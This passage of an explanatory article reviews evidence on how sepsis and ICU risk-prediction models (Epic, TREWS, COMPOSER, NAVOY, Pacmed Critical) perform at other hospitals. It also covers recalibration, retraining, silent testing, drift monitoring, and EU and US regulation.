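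A fall in mortality of more than half would be extraordinary for a phone call to a nurse, and there are good reasons to doubt it. There were only 22 deaths, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 24 percentage points. The investigators also used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the direction they hoped for. The p-value for the main outcome, length of stay, was 0.042. The usual two-sided test would double this to 0.084, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

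Half of the ten-death difference also came from patients without a sepsis code. The tool may account for some of that half, since a patient whose infection was treated in time might never have received the code. But an ordinary imbalance between two small groups could also produce this difference.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An Algorithm Driven Sepsis Prediction Biomarker* lists the trial as open-label, so staff could learn which patients InSight was monitoring and may have watched them more closely for that reason alone. The US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health funded the work, but all five investigators either worked for Dascena or received research funding from it, and the two Dascena employees did the statistical analysis.

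Dascena later reported a drop of nearly 40% in deaths from severe sepsis, based on 75,147 visits to several hospitals, according to CLP Magazine's *Study Evaluates Effect of Machine Learning Algorithm on Severe Sepsis Prediction*. Patients were not assigned at random, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the drop. A larger randomised trial was meant to test the algorithm's effect on deaths. Epistemonikos' *RCT of Sepsis Machine Learning Algorithm* (2020) describes a plan to enrol emergency patients and inpatients at three hospitals from January 2020 to February 2021, with death in hospital as the main outcome. Dascena's registry entry, *RCT of Sepsis Machine Learning Algorithm*, now lists the trial as "withdrawn", the status registries use for trials that stop before enrolling anyone.

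### Boston models in Malmö and Shanghai

The Swedish company AlgoDx also used MIMIC-III to develop its neural network for predicting sepsis, NAVOY Sepsis. *A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm for Intended Intensive Care Unit Use* (Persson, Östling and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.90 for predictions up to three hours before onset. AlgoDx then tested the model on new patients in the ICU of Skåne University Hospital in Malmö from December 2020 to September 2021.

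The trial randomised 304 patients to two groups. Staff received NAVOY's alerts for one group but did not see its predictions for the other. The second group gives a fairer measure of accuracy, because a correct alert can lead staff to give antibiotics before any organ fails. The patient then never meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert is counted as false. Three hours before the onset of sepsis, NAVOY had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%.

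This is the most direct evidence that a model built on records from Boston can be reasonably accurate in live use at a foreign hospital. But the trial covered only one ICU and was run by the company that makes the product, according to AlgoDx's *Early Prediction of Sepsis (ExPRESS)*. It did not show a consistent reduction in deaths in the group with alerts, according to Lee and colleagues.

The UCSF trial, with 67 patients in one group and 75 in the other, was too small to reliably detect a modest fall in mortality. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 17%, a trial needs about 2,600 patients in each group. In a trial as small as UCSF's, only a very large difference counts as statistically significant, so a significant result usually exaggerates the true effect.

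The sepsis warning system SEPRES had a smaller test at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. Its developers trained it on MIMIC-III data from Boston and then adapted it to Ruijin. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* reports that starting from the Boston data reduced the number of local records they needed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 on 453 stored Ruijin records and 0.86 to 0.90 on 67 patients in the working ICU. With so few patients, the difference may be due to chance.

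A model can be nearly as accurate in daily use as on stored records. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, 2022) reports on models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at three German hospitals, each with its own versions trained on its own records. The average AUROC was 0.948 on stored records and 0.942 in daily use, but it fell to 0.863 when Sun's team ran each hospital's models on the live data of the other two. Moving to another hospital lowered accuracy far more than moving from stored to live data. These figures are for predictions at discharge, when the record is most complete, so they are weak evidence about early warning. Sun also works for the company that supplied the models.

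### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, whose record system Beth Israel Deaconess adopted in 2024, makes the most widely used sepsis model in the United States. The company built the first version on private records from three American health systems, not on MIMIC, and supplied it to its customers. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays (18%).

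| | Stays |
|---|---|
| With an alert | 6,971 |
| With an alert and sepsis | 843 |
| With an alert and sepsis, where staff had not given antibiotics in time | 183 |
| With sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false. The third row matters most to a hospital because an alert adds little if the patient is already getting antibiotics. Staff would have had to examine 38 patients with alerts to find one who had sepsis and had not been treated in time.

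The AUROC measured at Michigan was 0.13 to 0.20 lower than the company's figures, a drop about as large as the Boston model's in Berlin. So building a model on several hospitals' private records does not guarantee that it will perform as well at other hospitals. Part of the gap may come from the definition of sepsis, which alone changed the AUROC by 0.09 in the study by Dutta and colleagues.

That study used Epic's newer approach, in which a hospital trains the model on its own patients. The model scored 0.89 on the Sepsis-3 definition, far above the 0.63 in Michigan. The two results come from different patients, labels and model versions, but the gap is consistent with Sun's finding that local training makes a large difference. Lee and colleagues cite a multicentre evaluation of version 2 of the Epic model, published in 2026, as evidence that accuracy, calibration and the number of alerts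 can still differ between institutions.

Some models built on private records have done well elsewhere. Singla and colleagues describe a test of Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University, on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.18 to 0.25, so at an alert threshold low enough to catch most cases, most alerts would be false alarms.

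### TREWS and COMPOSER

There is evidence on deaths as well as accuracy for two systems that hospitals put into daily use. The first is TREWS (Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System), which ran in five hospitals of the Johns Hopkins system. Its predecessor by the same group, TREWScore, was built on MIMIC-II, according to Lee and colleagues, but the version in the hospitals used the health system's own records.

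Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS*, followed 590,736 patients monitored by TREWS, a sepsis alert system. In 6,877 patients with sepsis, the alert came before the first antibiotic. Among these, patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours had a risk of death 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for how ill they were.

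All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones and has no comparison group of hospitals without TREWS. Clinicians probably respond faster on quiet shifts, when patients also get better care in other ways, and they may confirm an alert sooner when the infection is obvious and therefore easier to treat. The adjustment can account only for what staff recorded. If the difference is real, the benefit depends on clinicians responding to the alerts.

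COMPOSER, a neural network built on the records of two American health systems, has a check that can stop it from giving a prediction when a patient is too unlike those it was trained on. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 adults with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments from January 2021 to April 2023. Nurses began to see COMPOSER's alerts in December 2022, and 5,065 of the patients came before then and 1,152 after.

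*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), and compliance with the sepsis bundle (a standard set of early tests and treatments) rose by 5 points. Among 1,152 patients, a 1.9-point drop is about 22 fewer deaths, and the interval corresponds to between 3 and 40 fewer.

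In a before-and-after study, the effects of anything else that changed at the same time can be mistaken for effects of the tool. In the study by Boussina and colleagues, the period before the alerts included the worst waves of COVID-19, and the period after covered only five months. They used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the alerts, but the model could adjust only for measured changes.

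The extra 5% of patients who received the full bundle probably don't account for the whole fall in deaths. If they did, their survival rate would have had to rise by 38 percentage points (1.9 divided by 5), which is hard to believe. Some patients may have benefited from faster treatment without receiving the full bundle. Otherwise, part of the fall must have another cause.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on the quality of the model. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of alerts of all kinds and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert than without one. COMPOSER's relative reduction was about 17%, so it did no better than the average alert in those studies. A hospital might gain as much from any system that prompts staff to consider sepsis.

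Randomised trials could separate these explanations, but there are very few. Lee and colleagues pooled 34 studies, of which only the Malmö trial randomised its patients. They considered the prospective and randomised studies too few and too different to combine.

### From a correct alert to a better outcome

An alert prevents a death only if several things go right in turn. The model has to flag a patient who has sepsis or soon will. The alert has to come before staff have recognised the problem themselves. Somebody has to respond in time, and the earlier treatment has to improve the patient's chances. In a simple model,

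deaths prevented = N × s × u × r × e

where N is the number of patients with sepsis, s is the share that the model flags, u is the share of those whom staff are not yet treating, r is the share of these alerts that staff act on in time, and e is the fall in the risk of death from earlier treatment.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis a year. Its tool flags 80% of them, and 40% of those flagged are not already being treated. Staff act on 60% of the alerts for these untreated patients, which lowers each treated patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points. The tool then prevents about 10 deaths a year. Improving the model until it flags 90% of patients would raise this to 11, while keeping the original model and persuading staff to act on 90% of the alerts would raise it to 14. In Michigan, the tool flagged 33% of patients with sepsis, and 183 of the 843 it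 flagged (about 22%) had not received antibiotics in time. Even if staff had acted on every alert, the tool would have prevented only about 4 deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis, assuming the same 5-point reduction in risk.

Researchers can measure s well from stored records, and most of the research on MIMIC does this. They can also estimate u roughly by comparing the time of an alert with the time of the first antibiotic or culture. Singla and colleagues report that COMPOSER's predictions came a median of 12.2 hours before antibiotics in ICUs but only 2.1 hours before in emergency departments, where San Diego later installed it. But an order shows when a doctor acted, and the doctor may have suspected an infection for hours while waiting for a scan. The real lead over the staff is therefore shorter than the records suggest.

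No retrospective database can measure r, because the patients in it were treated by staff who never saw the alert. In the years before the UCSF trial, two randomised trials of rule-based sepsis alerts in ICUs found that treatment was no faster with the alerts. In one of them, clinicians hardly used the tool, which could not have been predicted from its accuracy on stored records.

The response to alarms also depends on staffing. Suppose a nurse needs ten minutes to check each of the Boston sepsis model's false alarms. The 67 false alarms a day for 20 patients in Berlin would then take about 11 hours, compared with about 5 hours for the 29 false alarms in Boston. On a night shift with few nurses, either the alarms go unanswered or other patients wait, and their records would not show that the alarms were the reason.

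The value of e is the hardest to estimate from records because of the same confounding by indication that affected the AI Clinician. False alarms will also lead some patients without sepsis to get antibiotics, and the drugs can cause kidney damage or resistant infections. MIMIC-IV includes patients who received unnecessary antibiotics because a doctor was worried, but no patients who were treated because of a model's false alarm.

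## What must a hospital do before it uses such a model?

A hospital can do a good deal to improve an imported model's accuracy before anyone sees an alert, although whether an alert helps a patient depends largely on how staff respond. The simplest correction needs data on about 100 local deaths, while a completely new model may need data on thousands of patients.

### Recalibrating the predicted risks

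Recalibration leaves the imported model alone and corrects each predicted risk p with a formula:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and p′ is the corrected risk. The number a moves all the risks up or down, and b spreads them out or draws them together. A value of b below 1 corrects risks that are too extreme, like those from Uddin and colleagues' model on eICU.

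Suppose an imported model predicts an average risk of death of 12%, but only 6% of the hospital's ICU patients die. The hospital can leave b at 1 and set

a = logit(0.06) − logit(0.12) = −2.75 + 1.99 = −0.76

A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. The shift takes this to −1.61, which is a risk of 17%.

This shift is only approximate, because it would bring the average to exactly 6% only if every patient had the same predicted risk. Suppose 90% of patients have a predicted risk of 5% and 10% have a risk of 75%, which also averages 12%. The shift lowers these risks to 2.4% and 58%, but the average is still 8%. Lowering it to 6% takes a shift of about −1.24, which turns the 30% risk into 11%. Statistical software therefore calculates the shift, a, from individual patients' predictions and outcomes, not from the two averages.

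Adding the same number to every patient's log-odds, or multiplying them all by a positive b, does not change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same. But the alarms do change, because if the hospital keeps its alarm threshold at 30%, then after the shift of −0.76 only patients whose original predicted risk was at least 48% will trigger an alarm.

Recalibration needs little data because it estimates only one or two numbers. The standard error of a is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of local deaths. With 100 deaths, a patient whose corrected risk is 17% could have a true risk anywhere from 14% to 20%. With 25 deaths, the range is 12% to 23%, which is still better than the uncorrected 30%.

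Intensive care doctors in Japan have used the method on a national scale. APACHE III-j, a severity score, ranked Japanese ICU patients by risk of death very well but predicted too many deaths. *Development and validation of the predictive risk of death model* describes a correction made with data from patients admitted between April 2018 and March 2019. The first version changed only a.

Recalibration fails when the model ranks local patients badly. *The pediatric transfer gap* tested models that use vital signs to predict death, applying them to children younger than those in the training data. The AUROC fell from 0.992 in preschool children to 0.587 in newborns, whose normal heart and breathing rates are much higher. Recalibration corrected the average predicted risk but could not restore the ranking. Retraining on about 180 local patients recovered most of the loss. A move from adults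 in Boston to adults in Berlin is a smaller change, so 180 may be a poor guide to how many patients a typical hospital needs.

### Adjusting or replacing the weights

If the ranking is wrong, the hospital has to change the model itself. It can re-estimate the few weights that depend most on local practice, such as the weight for having had a lactate test, and keep the rest. Or it can continue training from all the imported weights on its own patients, which researchers call incremental training.

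Continued training can make a model forget what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) studies this in models that move from one region's hospitals to another's. A hospital that uses the model only on its own patients may not care whether it still works in Boston, but it should care whether the model forgets rare conditions, because the imported weights may contain the only useful information about an illness that the hospital sees twice a year.

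Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these remedies in *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment*. They tested ELDER-ICU, which predicts death in hospital for ICU patients aged 65 or over, at 12 centres in four countries.

| | AUROC, imported model | Gain from retraining | AUROC, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Austria | 0.804 to 0.864 | not given | not given |
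| South Korea | 0.753 | 0.066 | 0.819 |
| China | 0.698 | 0.076 | 0.774 |

Incremental training improved the model at most centres, and full retraining clearly helped at the two Asian sites. Recalibration improved the predicted risks everywhere. The team used Platt scaling, the formula with a and b, and isotonic regression, which instead fits a series of rising steps to the observed death rates. Even after retraining, the Chinese site's AUROC was below every American and Austrian result for the imported model. Its patients may be harder to rank, or its records may contain less information, and retraining cannot fix either.

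### A Dutch product moves to another Dutch hospital

The two Asian sites differ from the American ones in many ways, but a model can also lose accuracy when it moves between similar hospitals in one country. *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (de Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023) tested Pacmed Critical, a commercial product that helps doctors decide when a patient can leave the ICU. It predicts whether the patient will return to the ICU or die unexpectedly within seven days. Its developers built it on 15,753 admissions to a university hospital in Amsterdam, where its AUROC was 0.78.

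De Hond's team ran the model on records from Leiden's university hospital, where 577 of 10,052 discharges (5.7%) were followed by readmission or death. The patients' age, sex and weight were nearly the same as in Amsterdam, and about 70% at both hospitals had received drugs to support blood pressure or the heart. But the hospitals used record systems from different companies, and their staff recorded items such as the Glasgow Coma Scale at different rates. The model's AUROC was 0.72 on Leiden patients from 2018 and 2019.

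The team then retrained the model on Leiden's own records and compared it with the Amsterdam version, which they had recalibrated for Leiden. Net benefit, used in the table below, weighs correct warnings against false ones. If the hospital acts on every risk above a threshold t, then

net benefit = (correct warnings − false warnings × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

A doctor who would keep a patient in the ICU at a 10% risk of readmission accepts nine false warnings for each correct one, so a false warning counts one-ninth as much as a correct one.

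| | AUROC | Net benefit, threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam model, recalibrated | 0.72 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Model retrained in Leiden | 0.79 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

At the 10% threshold, retraining gives a modest gain over recalibration alone, with 5 more correct warnings per 1,000 discharges and no more false ones.

Not all of the gain comes from new weights, because the Leiden version also had extra features, including the patient's ICU specialty. The gain also varied between patient groups. The retrained model had an AUROC of 0.79 for surgical patients, who made up 79% of Leiden's admissions, but only 0.62 for internal medicine patients, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.79.

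Five years of records were enough to retrain the model at Leiden. The version trained on patients from 2011 to 2015 had an AUROC of 0.79, and adding two more years did not improve it. If Leiden's admissions were spread evenly, those five years contained about 5,600 patients and 320 readmissions or deaths. In the eICU experiment by Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, a model trained on 2,400 local patients still did worse than an imported one, which suggests that a much smaller hospital would do better to keep the imported weights. The two studies predicted different outcomes, so the number of patients at which retraining becomes the better choice could be well outside the range of 2,400 to 5,600.

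Retraining also takes labour. De Hond's team first had to match every feature between the two record systems and drop those with poor data. They warn that such tailored models take a lot of work to build and maintain, which limits how widely a product like Pacmed Critical can spread.

Retraining can damage a model that works. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death, staff respond with better care, and only 20 die. The hospital's records now show a 20% death rate for these patients. A new version trained on those records will predict a lower risk for similar patients, and staff who trust it may stop giving the extra care. Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York simulated this with 130,000 critical care admissions. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity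 after retraining, and that no way of updating the models worked in every situation.

### Training on several hospitals from the start

A developer can reduce the need for local repairs by training on data from many hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained neural networks on three of the four public databases together and tested them on the fourth. These pooled models usually did about as well as the best model trained on a single other database. Pooling is useful because a hospital cannot know beforehand which outside database suits it best. The pooled models still needed recalibration because they tended to overestimate risks.

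The team also tried five training methods designed to make models work at new hospitals. GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever hospital the model currently predicts worst. VREx penalises a model for larger errors at some hospitals than at others. CORAL pushes the network to represent patients from different hospitals in statistically similar ways, and Fishr pushes the gradients used in training to be statistically similar across hospitals. MLDG simulates use at new hospitals by setting some hospitals aside at each training step. The table shows the AUROCs for predicting kidney injury, and each column is the database that the team left out of training.

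| Training method | AmsterdamUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |
| VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| Fishr | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.696 |
| MLDG | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.825 |

VREx produced the largest improvement in the experiment, 0.071 on HiRID, but made predictions on the other three databases much worse. GroupDRO was the only method that never did significantly worse than ordinary training across the three outcomes and four databases, and it did significantly better in 2 of the 12 comparisons. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), and about one of the 12 comparisons would reach it by chance.

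As the team acknowledges, three training databases were probably too few for the methods to identify patterns that hold everywhere. The methods might do better with thirty databases. But earlier work on regions within eICU found that ordinary models transferred well from one region to another, so with enough hospitals the special methods may not improve on ordinary models.

Two other studies support pooling. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* (Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues, 2023) found that, with the same total number of patients, models trained on several cohorts did significantly better in new settings than models trained on one. *Predicting blood transfusion after ICU admission in five databases* (Schwinn, Sheikhalishahi and colleagues, 2026) added records from the university hospital in Augsburg, Germany, to the four public databases and compared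 pooled training with local training and with federated learning, in which hospitals exchange model weights but never patient records.

| Training | Area under the precision-recall curve at hospitals left out of training |
|---|---|
| One database | 0.37 to 0.90 |
| Four databases, federated | 0.45 to 0.91 |
| Four databases, pooled | 0.61 to 0.89 |

Pooling the data barely improved the best results but substantially improved the worst one. Federated learning, which hospitals like because each keeps its own records, did less well. The team simulated it on its own computers rather than running it across hospitals. The team also adjusted each database so that exactly 20% of patients received blood, which removed one of the differences that would exist in practice.

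### Does a model need to work everywhere?

Most of these remedies assume that a model should work in other hospitals. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that this aim can distract from the real aim of building systems that help at the bedside. Requiring a model to work everywhere can mean rejecting one that would be useful in a particular hospital. On this view, Leiden's retrained model is a success even if it fails in Boston. A hospital's own model could also keep using the timing of blood tests, which a model meant for every hospital would have to ignore.

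Many hospitals, however, cannot build their own model. An ICU with 60 deaths a year would need more than five years to collect as many outcomes as Leiden's five-year training set contained, and by then its treatments and software might have changed. It would also need people who can match features, train the model and maintain it. Small hospitals and hospitals in poor countries are the least likely to have the data or the staff.

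Mitchell, Dee and Celi discuss this problem in *Generalisability through local validation*, a comment on a South Korean eye-imaging model. They warn that research which keeps leaving out regions with little data may deepen health inequality between countries, and they argue that hospitals should test models locally. Celi also co-wrote the paper by Futoma and colleagues, so the two positions are closer than they look. Both papers reject the idea that one good external test makes a model safe everywhere.

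There is still disagreement about who should do the work. A large university hospital with thousands of recorded outcomes can realistically train its own model, and the Leiden result suggests that doing so is worthwhile. A small hospital gets more from a model that others have trained on data from many hospitals, provided it tests and recalibrates the model locally. This works only if some of those hospitals resemble it, and the public databases contain no small hospital from a poor country.

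### Testing in silence

Before a hospital decides on any of these corrections, it needs to know how well the imported model performs on its own patients, which it can find out cheaply by running the model on stored records. The precision of the results depends on the number of outcomes. In Leiden, the 2018 and 2019 patients probably included somewhat more than 100 readmissions or deaths, and the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.67 to 0.76. The interval for b was wider, from 0.72 to 1.28, so the test could not show whether the predicted risks were about right or clearly too extreme. A hospital that wants separate answers for surgical and medical patients needs that many outcomes in each group.

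The next step is a silent run on live data, with the predictions hidden from staff, because stored records don't show what data the model will receive in daily use. In a test on stored records, the model may use a blood result from the moment the nurse drew the sample, but in a silent run the result is available only after the laboratory reports it. A silent run also reveals features that never arrive because a device isn't connected to the record system, and measurements recorded in different units from those used in Boston. It shows how many alarms a nurse would get on a night shift, so managers can choose the threshold before the alarms are turned on.

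A silent run alone would take too long to give precise figures. The ICU with 60 deaths a year would need 20 months to record 100. A better plan is to estimate the AUROC and calibration from several years of stored records, and to use a few months of silent running to check that live data give the same predictions. If the model scores a patient at 22% on Tuesday evening and at 35% when the team reruns the same hours from the archive a month later, the archive contains data that staff did not have on Tuesday.

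The silent period is also the last time the hospital can measure the model's accuracy before staff start acting on its alarms. Once they do, treatment may prevent the event the model predicted, which makes a correct alarm look false.

### Watching for drift

A model that performs well in its first year can become less accurate later, as EuroSCORE did when it increasingly overestimated surgical deaths. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined how quickly this happens. Using 370,751 cases from two German hospitals, the company Dedalus trained models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury on records from earlier years, then tested them on later years up to 2021, including the pandemic.

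The AUROC did not change significantly from year to year in any of the six models. At one hospital, the kidney injury model had an AUROC of 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. But the predicted risks for delirium and sepsis drifted away from the observed rates. The drift was too small to change the net benefit at the thresholds the team considered useful, and the number of alerts did not rise sharply during the pandemic. At another hospital, according to the same study, a sepsis model's alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic, after which the hospital switched the model off.

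The German result is reassuring, but Dedalus sells such models and so has a commercial interest in it. The team took its sepsis and delirium labels from billing codes, so some of the apparent drift may come from changes in coding. A hospital that checked only the AUROC each year would have missed the drift.

Changes in a model's inputs can reveal a problem much sooner than patient outcomes can. If the model predicts 60 deaths in a year and 48 occur, the gap could still be chance. But if 90% of patients normally have a lactate result and the share falls to zero on a Monday, staff can find out the same day that something has happened to the laboratory's codes, as happened to the heart rate codes at Beth Israel Deaconess when the bedside software changed in 2008. A hospital can also track alarms per patient and average predicted risk each week without waiting for outcomes.

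A model becomes harder to monitor once it helps patients. If its alerts prevent deaths, the model will seem to overestimate risk, and someone may recalibrate it to predict lower risks and lose the benefit. One way to avoid this is to hide the alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients, as the Malmö trial did, but hospitals may find that hard to justify once they believe the tool helps.

### What reporting standards ask

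TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, helps a hospital judge the published evidence because it lists what a study of a prediction model should report. Researchers should say where and when their data were collected, and how the test data differ from the training data in setting, inclusion rules, features and outcome. They should also report any recalibration and, if they used data from several hospitals, how much the results vary between them.

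PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues published in 2025, gives readers of a study 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how it tested the model. The questions cover patients and data sources, features, outcome and analysis. The tool separates the risk of bias from applicability, meaning whether the study's patients, features and outcome match the reader's own question. A study of Boston patients who spent 48 hours in intensive care can have a low risk of bias and still be a poor match for a hospital that wants predictions at hour one.

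Neither guideline is law, and a paper that satisfies all 27 checklist items may still describe a bad model. The guidelines are useful because they help readers notice missing information. The stroke, sepsis and kidney models in earlier sections would all be easier to judge if their papers had stated exactly how the test data differed from the training data.

### European law

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Developers must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The data must also take account of the place and setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data from that setting counts as meeting this last requirement.

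The Act does not forbid a developer to sell a model in the Netherlands that was trained on MIMIC-IV. But the developer would have to explain why the database's Boston patients are representative enough, and testing the model on Dutch patient data would be the obvious way to do so.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, apply from 2 December 2027.

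Manufacturers wanted medical devices exempted from these rules. The trade association MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption and medical technology did not. However, the amended Act requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well. The Commission may then limit duties under Articles 9 to 15, which include the data rules in Article 10. So nobody can yet say exactly what Article 10 will require of a sepsis model.

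Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the developer's duties. A hospital that retrains a purchased model could fall under this rule if the original assessment did not provide for retraining. The amended article requires the original developer to help whoever takes over by providing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The new Article 4a lets hospitals that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. This matters in countries whose ICU records contain no data on race, though hospitals there would still have to collect the data first.

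### American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts software that supports a clinician's decision if the clinician can check the reasons for each recommendation, which is difficult when a neural network returns only a number. According to de Hond and colleagues, as of 2023 neither FDA approval nor European certification required evidence that a model worked at other sites. They cite a finding that fewer than a third of FDA-approved machine learning models had reported a test at more than one site. In December 2024 the FDA issued guidance that lets manufacturers describe future changes, including adaptations to individual hospitals, in their original application and make them without applying again.

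A second set of rules, which is about to become weaker, covers electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified record systems that offer a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, how its developers validated it and how they will monitor it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they also include uses outside the tool's scope and descriptions of the training and test data. A hospital could use those descriptions to check whether a sepsis alert was trained on data from patients like its own.

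On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) released a rule that removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). One revision abolishes the fact lists, known as model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Developers also no longer have to apply risk management to these tools. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC justifies the cuts as a way to reduce developers' costs and leave them more time for what hospitals need. The rule was published on 28 October. Most of it takes effect on 27 December 2026, and some parts follow on 1 January 2027.

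The old rule never covered models that hospitals installed themselves, such as one from a published MIMIC-IV study. For commercial tools, American hospitals will have to obtain the same facts through their purchase contracts. The most useful facts to request are the hospitals and years in the training data, the inclusion rules, the exact definition of the outcome, when each feature becomes available, and the AUROC and calibration at each test hospital. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can still test the tool on its own records, as the University of Michigan did with a tool from Epic.
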